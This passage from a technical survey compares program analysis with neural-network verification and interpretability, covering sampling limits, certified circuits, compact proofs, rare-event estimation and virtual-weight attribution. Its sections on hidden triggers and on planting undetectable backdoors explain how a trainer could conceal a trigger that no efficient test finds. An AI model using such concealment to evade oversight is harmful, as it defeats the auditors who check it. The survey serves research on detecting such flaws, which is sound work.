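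Some of the failures may come from the test itself. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python task, the replacement values came from the same input and pushed the circuit towards predicting that input's parameter, `file`.

Wu and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about extreme scores. The score they examine divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. Suppose changing a subject from plural to singular shifts the model's preference between verbs by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.72. The ratio is 0.90, so the error is 0.10. If the shifts on another sentence are 0.02 and 0.10, the gap is still 0.08, but the ratio is 5 and the error is 4. Wu and colleagues conclude that most such extremes are harmless. This argument does not directly apply to the KL divergence, which does not divide by the size of the model's effect.

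More recent work tries to make circuits less dependent on the choice of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete random examples from a dataset, extract a circuit from what remains, and keep only the parts that appear consistently. If each example has a 90% chance of deletion and a part must appear in more than 95% of the extractions, their formula guarantees, with high confidence, that up to five changes to the dataset would not affect the decision to include it:

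```
r = ⌊log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.9)⌋ = 5
```

The resulting circuits also worked better on unfamiliar images in experiments. But the guarantee covers which parts the method selects, not how the network behaves on a new prompt. If none of the 1,000 sentences in a dataset contain a romantic object, adding five that do would not change the certified circuit, even if the network handles those five differently.

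### What a clean sample can rule out

Random sampling does support a numerical claim about untested prompts. Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of prompts, and an analyst tests n prompts chosen independently. The chance of never seeing the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

| Prompts tested without an occurrence | Upper limit on the rate |
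|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

In worst-case testing, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use the same arithmetic to calculate that the largest of 59 independent scores has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. The 5% of cases above that percentile can be much worse.

A low rate can still matter at scale. If a service answers 100 million prompts a day, a behavior that never appeared in 10,000 tests could still occur 30,000 times a day.

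The limit also assumes that the samples are independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treated their million pairs as 1,000 independent samples because each input appeared in many pairs. Similarly, testing ten thousand variations on one template gives little evidence about other templates.

Attribution graphs weaken the limit further because they can miss a mechanism that was present. If an analyst would recognise the mechanism only half the time it is present, the limit doubles to about 6/n. Graphs also take a long time to read. Someone who reads 20 without finding the mechanism can only conclude that it occurs on less than about 14% of similar prompts, even if they never overlook it.

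Rare triggers are the hardest case. Suppose a network behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular four-token sequence, which appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The analyst would correctly report that the behaviour occurs on less than 0.03% of ordinary prompts. But this limit applies only to the distribution sampled, and an attacker who knows the sequence can trigger the behaviour every time.

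Coverage may not reveal the gap either. Each of the four tokens can be common, so other prompts may already have activated all the relevant neurons and features. In a program, an untested branch is at least visible in the code, often with the condition that leads to it, so Premise 4 is a more serious limitation for networks. Ruling out such a trigger requires an argument that covers every possible input.

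## What a guarantee over all inputs requires

To rule out a hidden trigger, an analyst has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once. Abstract interpretation does this for programs, and it also works on neural networks. It starts with a description of a set of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a description that includes every value the network can produce on that set.

### Intervals, lines and cases

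The simplest such description is an interval. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This is the absolute value of x, so y ranges from 0 to 1. Interval propagation gives a wider range:

```
x  in [−1, 1]   so   ReLU(x)  in [0, 1]
−x in [−1, 1]   so   ReLU(−x) in [0, 1]
                     y        in [0, 2]
```

The result is sound, but half of the range is spurious. For y to equal 2, both units would have to equal 1, but they are never active together. The intervals cannot express this because each one describes a single unit.

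An analyst can recover it by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a constant. If the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1.

Splitting the problem into cases also works. If x is at least 0, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. The same limit holds when x is at most 0.

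Lines alone are not always enough. Suppose the network instead computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). As x increases from 0, y rises to 0.5 and then stays there.

| Method | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 |
| Best straight-line limits | 0.75 |
| Straight-line limits after splitting at x = 0 | 0.5 (exact) |

### Why exact answers are expensive

A unit needs splitting into two cases only if its input can be either positive or negative, but n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that gives exact answers and tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

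Reluplex usually avoids most case splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, corrects the disagreements as it proceeds, and splits a unit into cases only when necessary.

No known method avoids the exponential growth on every network, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other hard problems, including 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

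A small network can represent any 3-SAT problem. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. Starting from 1 and subtracting one such unit per clause gives an output that equals 1 only if every clause holds. Each variable v can take any value from 0 to 1, so a second output sums ReLU(v) − ReLU(2v − 1) over all variables. This sum is 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Checking whether the first output can be 1 while the second is 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

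Verifying a ReLU network is still easier in principle than analysing a program. Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that is always right about a program's behaviour, while a ReLU network has a finite number of cases to check. Transformers also contain softmaxes and products of activations, which are not piecewise linear, so verifiers generally compute bounds for them that may be too wide.

### What verifiers can handle

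*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports how seven tools performed on a wide range of networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with case splits and adjusts the lines' slopes to tighten the result. In the main part of the competition, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

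The networks in the competition varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Region to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within fixed limits |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | a box around variants of one sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | one image, with each colour value changed by up to 1/255 |
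| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | one image, with between one and all of its pixels changed |

Competitors and other researchers proposed these problems, and the tools did not solve all of them. The two vision transformers had only two or three layers, with three attention heads, and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

None of the networks was a language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes that vector as input. A proof about the classifier does not cover sentences whose vectors fall outside the box.

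Premise 1, that static results hold for all inputs, is therefore true of most of these proofs only within the region each one covers. A proof about one photograph covers every image within 1/255 of it, far more than any test could check, but it doesn't cover other photographs. Proofs about every allowed input are feasible mainly when there are only a few inputs. To rule out a hidden trigger in a language model, a proof would have to cover every prompt that might contain the trigger.

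Soundness also depends on the verifier itself. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because of differences in rounding. One competitor, SobolBox, tests selected inputs and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation, although this verdict is unsound according to the tool's own description. Under a rule that tolerated small rounding differences, 437 of SobolBox's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had no such answers.

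### Certified circuits

Verifiers can also check whether a circuit matches the full network throughout a region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this by joining the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. α,β-CROWN then checks that their outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other:

```
‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ    for every input z in the region
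```

The researchers started with the full network and removed one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the check still passed. Each region consisted of small neighbourhoods around three test images. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a check that tested only sampled inputs, and then measured how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region:

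| Network's task | Parts | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Classify road signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Classify handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Guide a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

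All of the certified circuits held, by construction, and were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 19 filters, compared with 16.

A circuit's output also depends on what replaces the removed parts, usually zeros or the parts' average values. A second kind of certificate shows that the circuit matches the network on the chosen images when the removed parts take any values that an input in the region could produce. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter check.

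Removing parts one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose three parts compute p, q and q, and the network combines them with "exclusive or", so the two copies of q cancel. Removing either copy changes the output, but removing both does not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that, under certain conditions, requiring both certificates avoids this problem, because the procedure would already have removed any removable group of parts one by one.

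These certificates show that a circuit behaves like the network in the region, but not what any of the circuit's parts represent. The largest network tested had only 72 filters.

### Proofs that use an interpretation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved results about a transformer's entire input space. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Because there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, the researchers could run every one and compare the exact accuracy with what shorter proofs guaranteed:

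| Proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter but guarantees much less.

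These proofs rest on a simple interpretation, that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as a 40.

This structure reduces the number of cases to check because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If the model answers correctly on 40, 40, 50, 7 and on 12, 12, 50, 7, it must also answer correctly on 40, 12, 50, 7. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers.

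The shorter proofs also use the fact that the head's attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to. In the table of scores for every pair of numbers, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. Some proofs calculate this pattern's effect directly and bound the effect of everything else.

In their proofs, Gross and colleagues assume that the parts of a model an interpretation does not explain take whatever values would hurt accuracy most, a method they call pessimal ablation. The guarantee therefore holds even if the interpretation is wrong, because a poor interpretation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models that matched the interpretation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of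 a network's mechanism, and cites two later papers that develop the approach.

### Why errors accumulate

Compact proofs lose precision for the same reason as interval propagation. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f + g, where f = y, g = z − y, y is 0 or 1, and z is 0 or 0.1. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0. But a proof that minimizes each part separately gives 0 for f (at y = 0) and −1 for g (at y = 1). The total, −1, is too low because the two minimums use different values of y.

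Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by averaging g over z and moving that average, 0.05 − y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.05 and the remainder is at least −0.05, which gives the correct minimum of 0. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy of the third proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

This only works when the researchers know how the parts are related. Gross and colleagues could accurately approximate the table of attention scores with a single pattern. When they approximated each of the matrices that produce the table, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

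The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each unit in a layer adds up 100 inputs, with weights of 0.1 and random signs. If every input has an independent error of about 1, most of the errors cancel, and the output typically has an error of about 1. In the worst case, none of them cancel, and the output error is 10. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 1, but the worst-case limit is 1,000.

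A proof can avoid the worst-case assumption only by showing why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation. In a language model, interference between features could be one source of such errors. Discarding the small weights would shorten the proof but make it unsound.

### Estimates without sampling or proof

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has since pursued estimates that do not assume the worst case. It aims to estimate how often a network does something catastrophic when the behaviour is too rare to find by sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* says that an algorithm should be able to use an explanation of the network to make this estimate, even if no person can understand the explanation.

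Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took a first step with random-weight networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method describes the probability distribution of the values in each layer without running the network on any individual input.

The absolute-value network shows how this differs from using intervals. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have a variance of 0.34. If they were independent, y would have a variance of 0.68, but the correct figure is 0.36. The two units are never active together, which gives them a covariance of −0.16, and this enters the total twice:

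```
variance of y = 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36
```

Tracking the covariance preserves the relationship that intervals lose. Wu and colleagues also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. They update cumulants exactly when the network multiplies by a weight matrix, but have to approximate the effect of a ReLU. If they track cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. They prove this kind of result for polynomial activation functions, and their experiments show the same pattern for ReLUs.

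Tests on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer compared the method's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. If a behaviour never appeared in that many samples, the 3/n rule would only put its rate below about 0.05%. The method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical relative error below 30%, and it outperformed the alternatives down to about one in 57 million.

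Wu and colleagues prove that the error is small on average over random weights, but their proof does not bound the error for any particular network. They avoid the rapid growth of worst-case errors by giving up soundness.

It is not yet clear whether the method can work for trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another using their estimates, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the assumption of randomness may become less accurate as training proceeds. A future method might treat the weights as a mixture of learned structure and random noise, but finding the structure may require a record of how the network was trained. The current method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for ordinary text.

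### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some limits may also remain even with better algorithms. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that someone who trains a network for others can hide a backdoor in it that lets the trainer change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. Both of the paper's constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

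The first construction works for any model and hides the backdoor from people who can only run the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Testers without the key have almost no chance of producing one, however many inputs they try. Someone who can read the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

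The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm but tampers with its random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

This also limits sound verifiers. Suppose an efficient verifier certifies that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. If it is sound, it never certifies a network with this backdoor. But if it often certified honestly trained networks of the same kind, it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the result rules out. It must therefore fail to certify almost all of the honestly trained networks, even if they are safe.

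The second construction applies only to certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, so it does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a transformer trained in the usual way. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, so a buyer could block this particular attack by supplying them and checking that the training used them. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimating the behaviour of maliciously chosen networks will require information about how the weights were chosen.

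## Combining weights with recorded activity

Proofs that cover every input work only for small networks, and tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. Binary analysts face the same difficulty with large programs, so they often use hybrid analysis, whose results depend on both static reasoning and observed runs. Some methods for neural networks also combine the weights with recorded activity. These hybrid methods differ most in what they assume about behaviour not seen in any recorded run.

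### Static candidates and a slower check

A static tool can search thousands of programs for possible bugs, but most of its warnings may be false. *Arbiter* (Vadayath, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that finds candidates by static analysis and then examines each one with a slower method.

One of the bugs it checks for is a memory allocation that is too small. Suppose a 32-bit program calls a helper function to allocate n bytes, and the helper adds 16 bytes for its own records. A 32-bit number wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296, so if n is 4,294,967,290, the helper allocates only 10 bytes, and the program then writes past the end of the block.

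Arbiter searches for this bug in three steps:

1. Find every call to an allocation function, and trace the requested size back to an argument of the surrounding function.
2. Execute the code in between symbolically. Variables hold expressions such as n + 16 instead of numbers, and the tool collects the conditions for following that path. A constraint solver then looks for a value of n that meets the conditions and makes the sum wrap around.
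3. If there is such a value, include the function's callers and check again, up to three levels of callers. A caller might rule the value out, for example by limiting n to 1,000.

The check resembles execution, but the program never runs. Arbiter starts symbolic execution in the middle of the program, so any values that earlier code would have set are unknown. This keeps each check small, but it produces false alarms when the skipped code would have prevented the bug.

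Vadayath and colleagues applied Arbiter to 76,516 binaries from the Ubuntu Linux repositories. For the allocation bug, the number of candidates fell at every stage:

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Static search | 692,501 |
| Symbolic execution without callers | 31,436 |
| With one level of callers | 3,310 |
| With two levels | 1,037 |
| With three levels | 351 |

The final number of alerts was 436, because at an earlier stage the tool had traced some other candidates back to the start of the program. Across this and three other types of bug, Arbiter raised 1,130 alerts. The researchers judged 661 of them real and 410 false, and could not decide on the other 59.

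Arbiter's precision depended heavily on the type of bug. Of its 377 alerts about predictable seeds for random numbers, 372 were correct, compared with only 12 of its 158 alerts about text-formatting instructions that an attacker might control. In 103 of the false alerts about formatting, a harmless constant came from a caller at least four levels up, and Arbiter checked only three levels.

Running the programs would probably have found fewer of these bugs. The researchers wrote inputs that triggered 25 of the allocation bugs, then ran AFL, the input generator described earlier, on five of the affected programs for 24 hours each. AFL triggered the known bug in two of them, and only when the researchers told it which argument or setting to vary.

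### Recorded facts inside a static analysis

An analyst can also use recorded runs during the static analysis, so that one correction improves every later step. *Hybrid Pruning* (Das, Bose and colleagues, 2022) does this for pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. Its tool needs source code because it adds recording instructions during compilation, but imprecise pointer analysis causes much the same trouble in binaries.

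In the example program, static analysis finds that a pointer could refer to any of four buffers. The program stores user input in the buffer the pointer refers to, so the analysis marks all four as untrusted and warns wherever the program uses data from one of them as an array index. In the recorded runs, the pointer referred to only one buffer when the program stored the input, which makes three of the five warnings unnecessary.

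Das and colleagues offer two ways to use the recordings. The opportunistic mode uses recorded facts for instructions that ran and static results for the rest. The propagation-only mode starts with only the recorded facts and uses static rules to extend them to code that did not run.

| Analysis of the example | Warnings | Real bugs found | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static only | 5 | 2 | 3 |
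| Opportunistic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Propagation-only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The propagation-only mode misses a bug in a block that no test reached. A pointer gets its address inside that block, so the recordings contain no information about it to propagate. The opportunistic mode works out the address from the code.

Static analysis gave a total of 3,140 warnings on 12 programs written for a security competition. The opportunistic mode reduced this to 2,271, and the propagation-only mode to 1,837. The researchers also tested eight versions of common GNU utilities. The opportunistic mode found 19 of the 20 known bugs in the two collections, and the propagation-only mode found 15.

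Das and colleagues describe the approach as inherently unsound, even with the conservative fallback. For example, a program might call a squaring function from two places, once with the constant 50 and once with a number from the user, which may be large enough to overflow. If the tests reach only the call with the constant, the tool uses the fact it recorded about the multiplication for both calls and misses the overflow. The fallback doesn't help because it covers only code that never ran, and the tests did run the multiplication, though with too few different values.

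### Sampled paths

Abstract interpretation loses precision when it merges the descriptions from different branches. *BDA* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this loss by choosing complete paths through a binary at random and analysing each one separately. It gives the program's inputs random values and, without running the binary, calculates which memory locations each instruction would read and write. It does this to find dependences, which are pairs of instructions where one can read what the other has written.

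BDA chooses paths so that each is equally likely. Suppose a program makes five checks in a row and exits as soon as one fails, which gives six possible paths. BDA counts the paths beyond each branch and weights its choice by those counts. It continues past the first check with probability 5/6, past the second with probability 4/5, and so on, so each path has a probability of 1/6. If it tossed a coin at each check instead, it would take the path through all five only once in 32 attempts on average.

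Sampling all paths equally gives a probabilistic guarantee. If a fraction k of the paths reveals a dependence, the chance of missing it in N samples is:

```
(1 − k)^N        k = 0.0005, N = 10,000:   about 0.7%
```

The same arithmetic limits how common an unseen behaviour can be after a clean sample of prompts. It applies to one dependence at a time, so if 1,000 dependences each had a k of 0.0005, BDA would miss about seven on average. The guarantee also assumes that k stays the same when BDA cuts long loops short, and analysts usually don't know k.

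After sampling, BDA merges values from different branches to find dependences on paths it did not sample. Zhang and colleagues compared its output with the dependences they recorded while running a standard set of programs. BDA missed an average of 0.19% of these, compared with 4.57% without the merging step. Alto, a conservative tool, missed none but reported 75 times as many dependences as BDA. A tool that uses strided intervals finished within 12 hours on only one program, where it reported 23,068 dependences and BDA reported 3,347.

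The miss rate of 0.19% compares BDA with observed behaviour, D, not possible behaviour, T. The recorded runs covered 81% of the code, so nobody knows how many dependences BDA missed in the rest. BDA's output is also imprecise. About half of the dependences it reported connected instructions that handle different types of data, which suggests that most of that half were spurious.

BDA can still find behaviour that running a program does not reveal. One malware sample tries to contact a remote server every five seconds and does nothing else until it succeeds. The server was offline, so Cuckoo, a tool that runs malware in an isolated environment, recorded no further activity. BDA analysed the code beyond the waiting loop and found that the malware would execute files from a list of directories.

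Another approach, concolic execution, alternates concrete and symbolic execution. For example, a program might crash if 3x + 1 equals 22. The tool runs it with x = 3 and records the condition that avoided the crash, 3x + 1 ≠ 22. It then reverses the condition, solves for x = 7, and runs the program again with that value. A random 32-bit number would have about a one in four billion chance of being 7. The number of paths makes concolic execution difficult, and Vadayath and colleagues note that such tools scale poorly to real-world binaries. Babić, Martignoni and colleagues (2011), in *Statically-Directed Dynamic Automated Test Generation*, therefore use static analysis of the binary to decide which paths to explore first.

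### Weighting connections by activity

A transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its recorded activity multiplied by the virtual weight between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, split this product into an input-dependent term, the activity, and an input-invariant term, the virtual weight.

The method includes an input-invariant term because an experiment on one prompt leaves too many possibilities open. An experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames helped activate a later feature. On other prompts, a feature for English surnames might do the same, or the later feature might stay off even when a Polish surname is present. The virtual weights show which earlier features could contribute directly, including those that were off in the experiment.

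The split works because a transcoder replaces the MLP. In the original network, the signal passes through neurons whose response depends on the rest of the input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z − 2), where z is the source feature's activity. A small change in z affects the output when z is 5 but not when z is 1, so no fixed weight can describe the connection. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that earlier methods have this problem, since they traced sparse autoencoder features through the original MLP.

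An analyst who wants one number per connection can average the contribution over a large sample of text. If the average counts only tokens where the target is active, the result is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

```
ERA_ij   =  E[ 1(a_j > 0) × a_i ] × V_ij

TWERA_ij =  ( E[ a_j × a_i ] / E[ a_j ] ) × V_ij
```

Here a_i and a_j are the activities of the source and the target, and V_ij is the virtual weight between them. E is the average over tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Ameisen and colleagues adopted ERA from the work of Dunefsky and colleagues and added the target-weighted form, TWERA. The factor in front of V_ij in TWERA is the average activity of the source, where each token counts in proportion to the target's activity. Both scores combine a static quantity with a dynamic one, and they can rank connections very differently from the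 weights alone:

| Pair | Virtual weight | TWERA factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| B | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 |

Pair A's virtual weight is 24 times larger than pair B's, but pair B's TWERA score is about 330 times higher. Pair A's factor would arise if its target were active at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens and its source were active on only one of them, also at strength 1. In pair B, the source has an activity of 8 whenever the target is active. An analyst would expect interference to produce pairs like A. A threshold on virtual weights would have discarded pair B because its weight is small.

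When some targets are active much more often than others, TWERA's division by E[a_j] removes the advantage that common targets have under ERA. Suppose pair A's target is active on one token in ten, pair B's is active on one in 10,000, and ERA is 0.00012 for pair A and 0.00004 for pair B. Pair A ranks higher because its target is common, even though pair B's source contributes much more whenever pair B's target is active.

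Neither score handles inhibition well. In the earlier example, a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from its default inputs and −5 from features for Michael Jordan, which keeps it off. The Michael Jordan features are decisive, but the "can't answer" feature's activity is zero whenever they are strongly active, so both scores are zero, as they would be if there were no connection. If the inhibition were weaker and left the "can't answer" feature slightly active, the scores would be negative.

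### An accounting of 331 million weights

A score based on two features also doesn't show whether their connection affects the model's output. In a Transformer Circuits Thread note on interference weights, Turner, Wu and Batson measured this effect directly for the one-layer model. They rewrote the model as connections among tokens, positions, transcoder features, attention scores and output logits. The model has no rescaling step, so each connection is an exact product of matrices.

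The rewriting turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. The rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original when it includes an error term for whatever the transcoder misses.

In one example, the word ACETYLCHOLINE appears in capitals in the title of a scientific paper, and the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, the path through attention scores "ely" highest, and the path through the MLP scores "ATION" highest. No path scores "E" highest, but all three score it fairly highly.

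The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions there worse. To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues used two measures. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, they are:

```
effectiveness  =  ½ × w² × E[ s² × p(1 − p) ]
helpfulness    =  average loss without the weight − average loss with it
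```

Here, s is the activity of the source, and p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether the change improves or worsens predictions. Helpfulness is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them.

A large weight can be ineffective if it leads to a token that is never plausible. Suppose the source's activity is 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026, about 13,000 times higher.

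The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "E" moved up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The top results were all plausible endings in capital letters.

Sorting by effectiveness gave less clear results in other parts of the model. The largest weights of the feature for Chinese text were already useful, so sorting changed little. A feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights towards Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moved those down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones near the top.

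The feature for newlines in program code shows why inhibition matters. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but a second path through attention almost cancels them. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, while other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. Attention supplies the information that the text is code, and the negative weights usually keep the feature off at whitespace other than newlines.

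Effectiveness can detect this because Turner and colleagues calculate it, for weights that lead to a feature, by removing the weight's contribution and recalculating the feature's activity. In the Michael Jordan example, removing the −5 contribution would raise the "can't answer" feature's activity from 0 to 3, so the connection's effect on that feature is −3 instead of 0.

To see whether these examples were typical, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most helpful weight had at least ten times as much influence as any harmful one.

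They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability, as a geometric average.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
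| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. But the remaining 50 million weights are far too many to read, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original model's parameter count, made predictions much worse.

A better score is unlikely to shorten the list much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% improved predictions on average over a billion tokens. Keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the total benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve an estimated 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage.

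Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description, a problem that parameter decomposition tries to solve. Measuring helpfulness for every weight also took too much computation, even in this tiny model, and the researchers do not expect effectiveness to scale well to frontier models for most types of connection. ERA and TWERA are substitutes that need less computation.

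The small increase in loss is an average over ordinary text, so the discarded weights could still matter for some tokens. An average increase of 0.01 nats could come from an increase of 1 nat on one token in a hundred and no change on the rest.

Researchers can also try to prevent interference during training, whereas an analyst who receives a finished binary can't change how it was compiled. One method trains transformers with most weights held at exactly zero. Another lets each transcoder feature connect to only a few earlier features. Turner and colleagues note that sparser weights make a transformer less capable, and that a replication found some of the resulting small circuits unfaithful to the model's computation.

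### How far the combinations correspond

Each way of combining static and dynamic analysis for programs has at least a partial counterpart for networks:

| For programs | Closest counterpart for networks |
|---|---|
| Static candidates, then symbolic checks (Arbiter) | Candidates from the weights, then runs of the model (WeightLens) |
| Recorded facts inside a static analysis (Hybrid Pruning) | Virtual weights multiplied by recorded activity (ERA, TWERA) |
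| Abstract analysis of sampled paths (BDA) | Proofs about regions around sampled inputs |
| Alternating concrete and symbolic execution | Concolic testing of neural networks |

WeightLens tests its candidate tokens by running the model, and Wang tested a cluster of attention heads by ablation. These checks differ from Arbiter's mainly in that a negative result is less conclusive. A token that does not activate a feature in one run might still activate it after different text, whereas if Arbiter's solver finds no value that causes an overflow, none exists in the fragment as the tool models it.

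Concolic testing adapts naturally to ReLU networks. Running the network on one input shows which units are on, and as long as the same units stay on, the output is a linear function of the input. A solver can then look for an input that switches a chosen unit on or off. Researchers have tested image classifiers this way since 2018. Language models are harder to test because their inputs are discrete tokens and the softmax in attention is not linear even when no ReLU switches.

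BDA is the hardest of the four to reproduce in a neural network. Certified circuits come close, because each proof covers whole regions around sampled images. But BDA can count the paths in a control-flow graph, so it can give a rarely executed path the same chance of being sampled as a common one. In a ReLU network, the equivalent of a path is a combination of units that are on and off, and most combinations chosen at random would be ones that no input can produce. Sampling real prompts avoids these impossible combinations, but rare behaviour stays rare in the sample.

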